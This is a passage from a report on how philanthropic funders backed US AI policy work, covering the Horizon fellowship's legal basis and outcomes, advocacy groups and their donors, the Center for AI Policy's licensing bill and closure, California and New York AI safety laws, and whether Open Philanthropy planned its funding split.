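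Horizon pays fellows once their placements begin. In the 2027 class, junior fellows receive $78,000 a year, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. Each also receives $17,000 in place of benefits and smaller sums for training and moving. Junior placements last six months and the others twelve, with a possible second term. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency.

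The host supervises and fully directs the work. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and hosts set the agenda together, while Horizon occasionally checks in to offer career advice. Much of the fellows' work has little to do with catastrophic risk. One helped run the health department's program of free home tests and masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, and others have studied biotechnology research in Russia and technology infrastructure in Africa. Katz's work was closer to the funder's interests. Katz, who came from the chipmaker Nvidia and has a doctorate in physics, worked on Heinrich's technology and energy portfolio and supported the Senate AI Caucus.

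### How a nonprofit can pay someone who works in government

Section 209 of the federal criminal code generally bars federal employees from accepting a salary from a private source for government work, so a charity cannot simply top up or replace a civil servant's pay. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) provides a lawful alternative by letting agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities, Indian tribal governments and certain other organizations. The agency can fund all, part or none of the cost, according to Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*.

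The regulations are in the eCFR, the official online code of federal rules, under *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency certifies that the nonprofit meets this test. The agency, the nonprofit and the employee then sign a written agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by up to two more.

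A researcher who has worked at a qualifying think tank for a year could spend two years at the Commerce Department this way. The think tank could keep paying the researcher's full salary, and the researcher would have the right to return to the old job or a comparable one. While at Commerce, the researcher could lead a project but could not formally rate a civil servant's performance. Federal conflict-of-interest laws would apply, including the ban on taking part in matters in which the think tank has a financial interest.

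Horizon's fellowship fits this model awkwardly. The regulations require at least 90 days' prior employment in a career position with the lending organization, but Horizon starts paying a salary only when the placement begins. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the government's personnel office (OPM), adds that agencies should not use the program "to facilitate career changes" or offer borrowed staff permanent jobs. Horizon promises its fellows the start of a new career. OPM also advises that the side that benefits more from an assignment should usually pay the larger share, which is hard to reconcile with a charity that pays everything and says it wants nothing from the fellow's work.

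None of this shows that any placement broke the rules. Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that it would pay some fellows through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organization, depending mainly on what the host required. The IPA allows people working in federal agencies to receive outside salaries. A fellow already employed by an eligible institution could come in under it, and agencies have other legal authorities for taking on outsiders. Horizon's call for 2027 does not specify the legal authority for its agency placements, so its fellows in agencies may not all be IPA assignees.

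### The rules in Congress

The IPA does not clearly cover congressional offices. Its regulations define federal agencies to include the executive departments, the courts and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. They also let OPM add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch but do not name the offices of representatives and senators. Those offices host fellows under Congress's own rules.

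House members may not keep "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements their official budgets, and the House treats free labor as money. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) sets out an exception for internships, fellowships and similar programs that mainly benefit the participant's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. An outside organization with no link to a congressional office should run the program and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members may choose among the program's candidates but may not raise money to place fellows in their own offices.

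The most important restriction is that an office should not give fellows duties that would bring any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsor, apart from broadening the fellow's own knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company continues to pay a scientist while she spends a year with the House Science Committee. The committee may accept her as long as she does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company. The benefit is easy to identify in this example because the company has a financial interest. The rule is much less clear about whether a charity that wants better AI policy, and has no product to sell, benefits from a bill its donors would welcome.

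The educational test is also in some tension with how fellowships recruit hosts. An office wants a fellow for expertise its staff lack, but the House exception applies only if the fellow gains more than the office. Training and mentoring help a program meet that test. Fellows whom the House does not pay are not House employees and may not use House business cards, though the committee expects them to follow the House's code of conduct.

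According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, the Senate keeps public forms about its fellows, but the House doesn't require them. When POGO examined the Senate's records in 2016, it found that some senators had hosted fellows without filing the forms.

### Hiring, secondment and lobbying

An office normally pays its staff from its own budget, but an outside funder pays a fellow's salary. The job ends with the fellowship unless somebody finds money to continue it. This makes it easy for an office to try out a type of expert it has never employed. It also lets the funder influence which kinds of expert are available for free, even if the funder never discusses a bill with any of them.

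In a secondment, an employer lends out a worker who later returns, as under the IPA. Some fellows have a home institution, but Horizon mainly recruits people who are changing careers and who, if the program works as intended, will not go back.

Whether a fellow's work counts as lobbying depends on who gives the instructions. A think-tank author who emails a Senate aide the text of a licensing bill is lobbying, but a fellow in that office who drafts the same text because the senator asked for it is doing staff work. The charity that pays the fellow has not asked the senator to support anything. If it told the fellow to promote the bill, it would be using the placement to lobby. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, does not pass any on to fellows, and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policy outcomes. Critics quoted in the Washington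 Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* argue that the arrangement is still a conflict of interest.

### How many fellows, and where they go afterward

Horizon reports the size of its whole community more readily than the size of each class. When Antony Blinken was still secretary of state, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation by an organization that advises donors, counted more than 50 fellows placed. Horizon's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the call for applications that closed in August 2025, mentioned a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni. A year later the figure was more than 100. These are rounded minimums, so the differences between them give only a rough idea of annual intake, perhaps a few dozen at most.

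No comparable split by branch is available for the later classes. Horizon's 2027 call gives examples of past hosts, including the Commerce and State departments, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on China and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The list shows the range of hosts but not how many fellows went to each, so it is unclear whether two-thirds of fellows still go to think tanks, as in the first class, or most now go into government.

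Horizon most recently reported that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government after the fellowship. Founders Pledge had earlier reported that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. The lower figure does not establish that the program became less successful, because the two figures may count part-time roles or further study differently. Horizon's figure presumably includes alumni at think tanks, since it covers policy as well as government.

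Both figures are self-reported or rest on what Horizon and its fellows told an evaluator. Neither has a comparison group, which matters more than the gap between 90% and 100%. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that the program has to select people who are willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. If the selection works, most fellows will stay in policy, but some would have worked in policy without Horizon. Several members of the first class already had policy experience. Joseph Keller had been a senior director of congressional and federal relations at the American Psychological Association and had held a government science fellowship. Jess Rogers had worked in the State Department's nonproliferation bureau. The fellowship plausibly made more difference for someone like Katz, who came from a chip company.

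Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is relevant evidence, but people tend to speak well of a program that gave them a job, and Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors. It also wrote that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. A better test would follow finalists who narrowly missed selection and count how many were working in government three years later. If 70% were, the fellowship would have changed far fewer careers than the headline figure suggests.

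Even a large effect on careers would not show that policy improved. Zwetsloot himself expected many of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", coming mostly from having enough people around who can answer officials' questions about technology.

### TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships

In 2021, Open Philanthropy cited older programs as partial precedents for this model, including TechCongress, which places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices, and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which place scientists in Washington.

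The AAAS and TechCongress fellowships differ from Horizon in funding. Other scientific societies sponsor many of the AAAS congressional fellows, and federal agencies generally pay for the fellows they host. By paying, an agency shows how much it values the help, which it cannot show by hosting a free fellow. TechCongress relies on philanthropy, as Horizon does, but Horizon at first depended on one donor, which had designed the trial around its own priority areas.

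AAAS also has more formal entry criteria. It normally requires a doctorate, with an exception for engineers who have a master's degree and some experience. Horizon accepts people without a doctorate, and its junior level is open to recent graduates. TechCongress is closer to Horizon in valuing practical technical experience, but it places fellows only in Congress, not in agencies or think tanks.

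All three benefit from strong demand for fellows. In 2019 AAAS had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows, and in 2020 TechCongress received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected, according to Open Philanthropy. When fellows can choose among seven offices, their preferences largely decide which party gets the help, so a class that leans toward one party will produce lopsided placements even if the program is neutral. A program that wants balance therefore has to recruit for it or steer its fellows.

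It is difficult to judge how evenly Horizon places staff between the parties. Of its first two congressional placements, one was with Heinrich, a Democrat, and the other was with a subcommittee, where each party has its own staff. Horizon has since placed people with the House committee on China, which Republicans lead, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Founders Pledge describes Horizon's advisory board as bipartisan. These examples show that Horizon can work with both parties, but a count of placements by party would be needed to tell whether they are balanced or to rank the three programs reliably on balance.

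### Agency placements since January 2025

The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and cut the federal workforce, which could have closed the agency track. Horizon still offered placements in federal agencies to the classes of 2026 and 2027. Its calls for applications do not give the number of fellows who were in agencies when the administration changed, or how many lost their posts or moved elsewhere, so the number in agencies may have fallen even though the track continued.

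Some likely host agencies shrank. CISA, where Einstein had her fellowship, lost about a third of its staff over the year to mid-2026 and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The White House then gave such agencies more AI work. In 2026, an executive order and a national security memorandum called for classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and fix software weaknesses. Six months earlier, the Treasury had done little on AI policy. Some agencies with important roles had a handful of full-time AI staff or fewer, so one more expert could noticeably expand what an office could do.

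Horizon responded with an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people as soon as possible, and only in the executive branch. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists its terms. Applicants must be US citizens with relevant experience, and Horizon encourages people who have served in government to apply. Fellows earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior fellows start at $250,000.

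Those salaries reflect a change in purpose. The original fellowship was meant to start careers, while the new program fills urgent vacancies with people who can already do the job. In 2023 Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that the fellowship would attract people who would not later work for a government salary. The standard federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, so a senior fellow on $250,000 would usually have to take a pay cut to stay in government. The new program seems to accept that some of its fellows will leave.

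Horizon now also sends AI specialists to the Energy Department's national laboratories through the AI for Science Fellowship, which it runs with Renaissance Philanthropy and two other groups. The fellows work on the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program to speed up research with AI. In Horizon Institute for Public Service's *The “AI for Science” opportunity*, Charles Yang, who helped set up the department's AI policy office, recalls that laboratory directors named skilled AI staff as their scarcest resource, ahead of computing power and money. Helping a laboratory use AI to find new materials is not closely related to the concerns about catastrophe that led Open Philanthropy to pay for fellows, but this administration has good reason to welcome the program.

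The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a part-time Career Accelerator for people who do not need a full-time placement. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists final-year undergraduates, mid-career professionals and professors among the intended participants. In 2025 the accelerator could cover up to $50,000 in career expenses, but Horizon excluded lobbying, campaign work and jobs at 501(c)(4) organizations, so it did not support careers at the groups that lobby for AI laws.

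The government has also begun to recruit technologists directly for temporary service. OPM's Tech Force, launched in 2025, aims to bring in about 1,000 of them, roughly ten times the number of fellows and alumni that Horizon reports. Zwetsloot argued in 2023 that fellowships were too small to be a long-term solution and that the government needed permanent in-house expertise. Tech Force is much closer to the necessary size, but its posts are also temporary.

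## Lobbying and public campaigning for AI legislation

CSET says it does not lobby, and Horizon takes no policy positions. The groups that openly lobby for AI laws are much smaller than CSET or RAND, and have received more of their money from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and individual donors than from Open Philanthropy.

### Four kinds of advocacy

Tax law limits *direct lobbying* by charities. By May 2025 several congressional offices had invited the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small 501(c)(4) in Washington, to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defense and spending bills. CAIP submitted fifteen proposals and pressed the offices to include them in the final text. Groups also hire outside firms to lobby. Neil Hill Global Strategies registered as a lobbyist for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The registration shows that ARI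 hired the firm to lobby, but not what the firm asked for in any meeting.

*Grassroots campaigning* recruits members of the public to persuade officials. PauseAI US wants a global treaty that bans artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, until someone knows how to keep it safe and under human control. Its more than 15 local groups hold information sessions and workshops where people contact their elected officials. CAIP also did what it called "grasstops" work, building relationships with the leaders of other organizations, such as the record industry's trade association. Congressional staff often asked what other groups thought of a proposal, and CAIP wanted to have an answer.

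*Public education* means telling people about a problem without asking for a particular bill. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute used an open letter to ask AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No company paused, but the letter introduced the subject to many people who had never thought about it.

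*Drafting model bills* means writing complete legislative text that a member of Congress could introduce. CAIP published its Responsible AI Act in April 2024. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, compared it with what senators had produced. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal released a one-page framework in September 2023 but had not published an accompanying bill by May 2025. Mitt Romney and three colleagues turned a two-page framework into a bill in eight months, but the bill covered only the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction. Writing a full bill requires settling questions that a framework can leave open, such as who may block a product and on what evidence.

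### The groups and their donors

| Group | Main work | Donors or funding position |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbied Congress for a licensing law, 2023 to 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund; individuals |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbies Congress, lately on chips; backed California's SB 1047 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Encode | Youth-led campaigning on state and federal bills | Future of Life Institute; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
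| Future of Life Institute | Open letters and lobbying; grants to other groups | Vitalik Buterin |
| AI Policy Network | Lobbies Congress on the security risks of very advanced AI | Seeking donors in 2025 |
| Secure AI Project | Develops and promotes state bills | Seeking donors in 2025, especially individuals |
| PauseAI US | Local groups and lobbying for a treaty | Seeking donors in 2025 |

The AI Policy Network has lobbied Congress since early 2024. Mark Beall, who previously worked on AI at the Defense Department, leads that effort and has talked about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) on Fox News and before the House committee on China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also makes national security arguments. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* calls for more federal investment in American chip factories, because the United States depends almost entirely on Taiwanese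 ones and a Chinese invasion would cut them off. This is easier to ask for in Washington than licensing, but it is less closely related to the worry about uncontrolled AI that motivates most of the group's donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the donor that appears most often. In 2025 it allocated $34.33 million, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's grant table lists $772,000 that year for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm, and $289,000 for its affiliated charity, the research arm. The lobbying arm received more than twice as much as the research arm, though its grant was under 3% of the fund's AI money.

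PauseAI US evidently did badly in at least one round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), since it headed an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund "SFF main round did us dirty!" The fund's donors have also changed. For 2026 it names Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Good Ventures, alongside Tallinn on many grants. For example, Moskovitz paid the larger share of a grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research. A simple contrast between Tallinn funding lobbyists and Moskovitz funding scholars therefore fits 2024 better than 2026.

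Open Philanthropy's public record lists few grants for AI advocacy. The main recipient is Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Eric Gastfriend founded with the former congressman Brad Carson. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* says it recommended $3 million over two years for the group, which it called a "nonprofit advocacy organization". In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, ARI now lists Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and several individuals among its supporters. ARI accepts no money from for-profit corporations.

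Open Philanthropy made a separate $3 million grant, also over two years, to the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), according to the funder's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* describes CRI as ARI's sister organization, a 501(c)(3) that does policy research and education while ARI lobbies. The two may share resources, but each must spend its donations on its own work.

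Two smaller grants went to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that has also hosted Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* lists $552,500 for "policy research and advocacy". A final grant of $423,500 followed in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant*. The Center for AI Safety received $5.16 million in November 2022, but the money went to the charity, not to its Action Fund, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Excluding that grant, the grants listed here total about $7 million, less than half of which went to a group that exists to lobby.

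Open Philanthropy could have funded more of this work through its Action Fund, which spent $58.6 million in 2024, according to tax filings published by ProPublica. The directory Grantable lists $2,948,728 of that year's grants as going to ARI, about 5% of the fund's spending. Another $6.4 million went to the Accountable Justice Action Fund, which works on criminal justice. So Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for political work, including some on AI. The true AI total may be higher, because funders do not publish every grant and have the most reason not to disclose political ones.

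### The Center for AI Policy and its bill

CAIP launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It wanted Congress to pass laws that would make companies less likely to build or release extremely dangerous AI. It worried most about biological weapons, AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and a gradual loss of human control over society.

CAIP concentrated on Congress because, in Green-Lowe's view, no other institution could both overrule the largest companies and make decisions that last. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Congress can override state laws, and it seldom repeals federal ones.

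The Responsible AI Act was a licensing bill that would have required developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to commission an independent audit of the risks. A small new federal office, with special powers to recruit technical staff, would then have checked whether the audit was accurate and complete, and could have blocked the release if it was not satisfied. In April 2025, CAIP revised the bill to appeal to Republicans, shifting some of the work from federal officials to private auditors, but release still required the government's consent.

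The rest of the bill dealt with harms that an audit might miss:

- Companies that jointly caused a catastrophe would share liability, so that a rich developer could not leave an insolvent partner to pay. Private groups could sue only over at least $1 billion in tangible damage, while the federal government could sue over major security risks.
- The largest data centers would have to meet cybersecurity standards and verify their customers. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter.
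- The government could act at once against a system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

CAIP did not ask for a pause in AI development. According to Green-Lowe, congressional staff met that idea with "blank stares", but proposing mandatory audits got CAIP second meetings with more senior people. He did want the government to be able to order a pause later, which would require it to know where the chips and data centers were.

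Opponents of such bills argue that they would hand the lead to China. Green-Lowe replied that extra testing would hurt the United States only if a company that skipped safeguards happened to build a superintelligence that shared its makers' values, and China was also so close behind that three weeks of testing decided the race. He thought this less likely than China choosing to be careful too. His argument would be much weaker if the new office took a year over each model instead of three weeks, because the delay would do much more harm to American companies. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, attacked the bill in *Reason* magazine, and in July 2024 the Center for AI Policy called his critique "deeply misleading".

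### 406 meetings and three edits

In just under two years, with an average of about six full-time-equivalent employees, CAIP reported 406 meetings with congressional staff, 20 events, 46 mainstream press appearances and 14 research papers. The events included panels on AI and music or AI and education, which drew staff who would not have come to hear about catastrophe. In February 2025, 14 university teams demonstrated AI risks on Capitol Hill, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the exhibits.

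Nobody outside CAIP can confirm the figure of 406 meetings, because federal lobbying reports list issues and spending, not individual meetings. It is plausible for a team of that size, at about four meetings a week. Green-Lowe also claims that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter. Spread evenly over two years, 406 meetings would cover about 50 people every quarter. Congress has 535 members and, by his count, about 250 committees and subcommittees, so the total supports his claim only if a few dozen aides handle most AI policy or if the pace was much faster toward the end.

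CAIP's strongest claim, and the hardest to check, is that three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. Green-Lowe said the edits would have given a safety office more power, protected safety officials' financial independence, or assigned new powers to an agency able to use them. He would not name the offices because doing so would be "a serious breach of DC norms". That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders have no draft to compare with the final text. None of the three bills passed, in a Congress that passed very little, so the edits changed no law even if his account is accurate.

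CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills. Three sponsors quoted it in their press releases, and the House science committee linked to its statements. CAIP was the only organization listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to verify their customers. These public records show that congressional offices found CAIP's name useful, but not that CAIP won a vote.

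CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress in 2024. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, in wording similar to CAIP's candidate survey. The similarity does not prove that CAIP caused the letter, since a member interested enough to answer the survey might have written to the companies anyway. Green-Lowe's claim that CAIP helped turn press coverage of AI safety groups from suspicious to sympathetic is even weaker, because many other groups and events were affecting the coverage at the same time.

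Green-Lowe never expected quick results, because he thought Congress would act only after a mass movement or a disaster. He wanted a finished bill and friendly staff to be ready when it did. He believed the AI safety movement had wasted such a moment in spring 2023, when alarmed members of Congress were listening but advocates had no concrete policy and no lobbyists. This may well be a good strategy, but a donor could not have tested it in 2025, because the kind of event it depended on had not happened.

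### Hiring mistakes and closure

CAIP had trouble building a team. After it made its first professional hires in winter 2023, much of the volunteer team left. Green-Lowe had joined as legislative director but was soon also managing the staff and writing every funding application. CAIP had no fundraiser until October 2024. When it tried offering lower salaries, it attracted candidates with "serious and obvious problems". It did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025.

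The group also hired too fast. Some employees did not suit their jobs, the group lacked technical expertise for a time, and a reorganization fixed only part of the problem. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The group could grow quickly because it raised money easily. Green-Lowe estimated that in 2024, recruiting one employee took about 80 hours, while raising that person's salary for a year took about one hour. Some donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour Zoom call.

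CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, and by May 2025 it had about $150,000 left, enough for about a month. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and several other funders had given it nothing that year. Green-Lowe said none of them offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other opportunities, some had stopped believing in politics as a route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. He asked the public for donations within 30 days but did not raise enough, and CAIP closed later in 2025.

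Donors had earlier been more supportive of CAIP. An individual donor's review, *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), listed CAIP among its five top candidates, beside PauseAI US. The change probably had more than one cause. A general dislike of lobbying does not explain it well, because Open Philanthropy was funding ARI in the same period, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed CAIP, kept funding the Center for AI Safety Action Fund after CAIP ran short of money. Green-Lowe described ARI as concentrating on moderate bills, such as those giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology more money to write voluntary standards, while CAIP asked for binding rules.

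The fund also published figures that suggest how it ranked CAIP and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Its evaluators estimate how much good each further dollar to each applicant would do. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), published late that year, uses those estimates to simulate a larger budget. With an extra $5 million to distribute, the fund would have given CAIP nothing and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund $140,000. With an extra $10 million, it would have given them $90,000 and $290,000. The evaluators may have thought CAIP had enough money for the moment, so the zero is not a verdict on the group. But it does make CAIP a lower priority for additional money at a fund that was friendly to lobbying, months before Green-Lowe's appeal. The ranking could partly reflect CAIP's own record, or evaluators could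 have thought a bill as ambitious as CAIP's had little chance. The figures cannot separate these explanations.

### State bills in California and New York

The advocates made more progress in state capitals than in Congress. In California, an outside group that brings a bill to a legislator and campaigns for it is called the bill's sponsor. The legislature names the sponsor in its bill analyses, which makes credit easier to trace than in Washington. In New York, a bill's sponsors are legislators.

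| Bill | Lawmakers | Groups behind it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Scott Wiener | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security Action California | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Scott Wiener | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security Action California | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes | Secure AI Project worked closely with both lawmakers | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 |

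SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued a company whose failures led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. CAIP, which focused mostly on Congress, organized a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign. He vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

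The campaign nearly succeeded, partly because it drew support beyond people who worry about extinction. Green-Lowe credited Hollywood actors who feared that AI would replace them. He partly blamed the veto on California's members of Congress, who had pressed Newsom for it. He also pointed to the companies' resources. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, more than the $20 million budget of the civil division of California's justice department.

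In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill than SB 1047 that drew on a report from experts Newsom had convened after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It drops the audit and shutdown requirements and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The Secure AI Project joined Encode as a sponsor, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, was not listed as a sponsor.

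New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Each successful bill required less than the campaigners had first wanted. Neither law makes companies get permission before releasing a model, which was the central requirement of CAIP's bill. Both states acted within months of CAIP's closure. Green-Lowe had considered state legislation second best because Congress could override it, and Congress still can.

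## Whether the funders planned the split

By 2024 Open Philanthropy had funded much of the research and staff placement in this field, while Jaan Tallinn's fund, the Future of Life Institute and individual donors had funded most of the lobbying. The split is clear enough to look deliberate, but "planned" can mean at least three things.

A plan for the split would assign one group to study AI, another to supply staff and another to lobby. Funders who had such a plan would probably have left some trace of it, such as an agreed list of policy goals, a budget for each kind of work, or an understanding among donors about who would pay for what.

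A *preference* requires much less. A funder may consistently rate research above lobbying and choose its grants accordingly, without deciding whether anyone else should lobby. Evidence for a preference would be reasons the funder gave at the time and grants that match them.

The same division could have arisen without a plan. Tax law makes lobbying difficult for foundations, grantmakers can support only groups that exist, and different donors prefer different kinds of work. If these were the causes, the division should shift when the law, the available groups or the donors change, even if nobody's opinion of research changes.

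### Evidence of design

Open Philanthropy actively helped start CSET. In describing a later grant, Good Ventures calls CSET a think tank "incubated" by the January 2019 funding. Open Philanthropy says the center's first goals included preparing staff and students for policy jobs, so the funder expected its main research center to supply policy staff as well as research.

The fellowship, which began inside Open Philanthropy, pursued the same goal more directly. In its 2021 call for applicants, Open Philanthropy reasoned that US policy would shape how AI and biotechnology develop, and named CSET as an example host. Of the 15 fellows in the first class Open Philanthropy announced, at least three went to organizations it had already funded: CSET, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. Some hosts also received grants as part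 of the program, so one funder could support both a fellow and the fellow's employer.

The most explicit statement of strategy from this period is Luke Muehlhauser's 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, which describes four lines of funding:

| Line of funding | Purpose | Examples in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Learn how AI may develop and which policy goals would help | GovAI, a research center then at Oxford |
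| Research and advocacy | Advance the goals that the funder had come to favor | Two 2020 analyses of how to gain confidence that AI systems will work as intended |
| Field-building | Find and support capable people | Scholarships, career advice, GovAI |
| Training and advice | Inform governments and companies | CSET, the Wilson Center |

Muehlhauser also separated research from "practice and influence", meaning work that gets good ideas adopted. So by 2020 the funder had distinguished in writing between studying policy, training people and persuading officials.

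The classification is weaker evidence of a plan than it first appears. Muehlhauser was sorting grants that Open Philanthropy had already made, and GovAI appears under two headings. Both of his examples of advocacy are written analyses. None of the 37 grants he listed went to a group that mainly lobbied for AI laws, and almost no such groups existed in 2020.

### What the Nunn-Lugar story claims

The essay opens with the story of a foundation-funded report that preceded the Nunn-Lugar Act. The story's details matter because it could easily be taken as the model for Open Philanthropy's work in Washington.

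In 1991 the Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at nuclear facilities, many of whom faced severe financial pressure as the country broke up. The Carnegie foundation helped pay for a report by Ash Carter and his co-authors, and its president arranged the meeting at which they presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". He and Lugar brought in other senators and, by his account, built a consensus within three or four weeks.

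Muehlhauser concluded from this only that technology governance can have a very large effect by reducing the risk of a catastrophe. He wrote that such stories "help inspire and inform" Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. In the footnote where he denied any likeness between AI and loose warheads, he also wrote that he was not calling for aggressive arms control for AI as an urgent priority.

The story gives little support to the idea of a blueprint, because the same small team did the research, briefed the senators and helped write the law, leaving no division of labor for a funder to copy. The foundations' part may also be smaller than the summary implies. Another of the essay's footnotes quotes Carter's recollection that the two senators and their staff "were working on a similar scheme" when he briefed them. The report probably sharpened and sped up work already under way.

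The people in that room also agreed on what they wanted, since almost nobody in Washington thought it would be bad to have fewer unsecured warheads. In 2020, Muehlhauser could not point to any major AI policy with similar agreement behind it.

### Evidence against a blueprint

In a footnote to the essay, Muehlhauser acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of the "intermediate goals" it wanted to achieve, and that its expectations about them were still in great flux. An intermediate goal is a change, such as tighter regulation, that a funder pursues because it might make the arrival of transformative AI go better. Without such a list, Open Philanthropy could not have assigned anyone to campaign for particular policies.

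According to another footnote, annual spending on AI governance varied greatly with staff time and "especially" with the opportunities that turned up. The number of grants listed there also varied, with one in 2015, four in 2016, six in 2017, seven in 2018, two in 2019 and seventeen in 2020. The 2019 grants included the one to CSET, which was far larger than most of the others. Muehlhauser estimated the share of each grant that supported governance work, putting it above 90% for 22 of the 37, but he called these figures guesses that played no official role in budgeting. An organization following a detailed plan would normally know how much it was spending on each part.

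Open Philanthropy's annual reviews give the same impression. When Open Philanthropy announced in 2016 that AI would be a major priority for the year, it was not sure that it would find any very large grants to make. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Holden Karnofsky, then the organization's chief executive, recalled writing a year earlier that he could not tell whether spending in a given cause would go up or down, "because we don't know what sorts of opportunities we will find." Work on AI risk received about $40 million in 2017, of which $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI.

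CSET also fits this description, although it is the best example of planning by a funder. Open Philanthropy called the grant the best chance it could expect "for some time" to address one of the most important gaps it knew of. It had identified a need for well-informed advisers, then found that Jason Matheny's team could supply them. I would call that purposeful, but it differs from planning a set of institutions and filling each in turn.

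The field still lacked agreed goals in late 2022, seven years after Open Philanthropy had started work on AI. In October and November of that year, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. The researchers ran the survey because they regarded limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. If the funders had a plan, many people close to the field evidently did not know it.

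### The arithmetic of sign uncertainty

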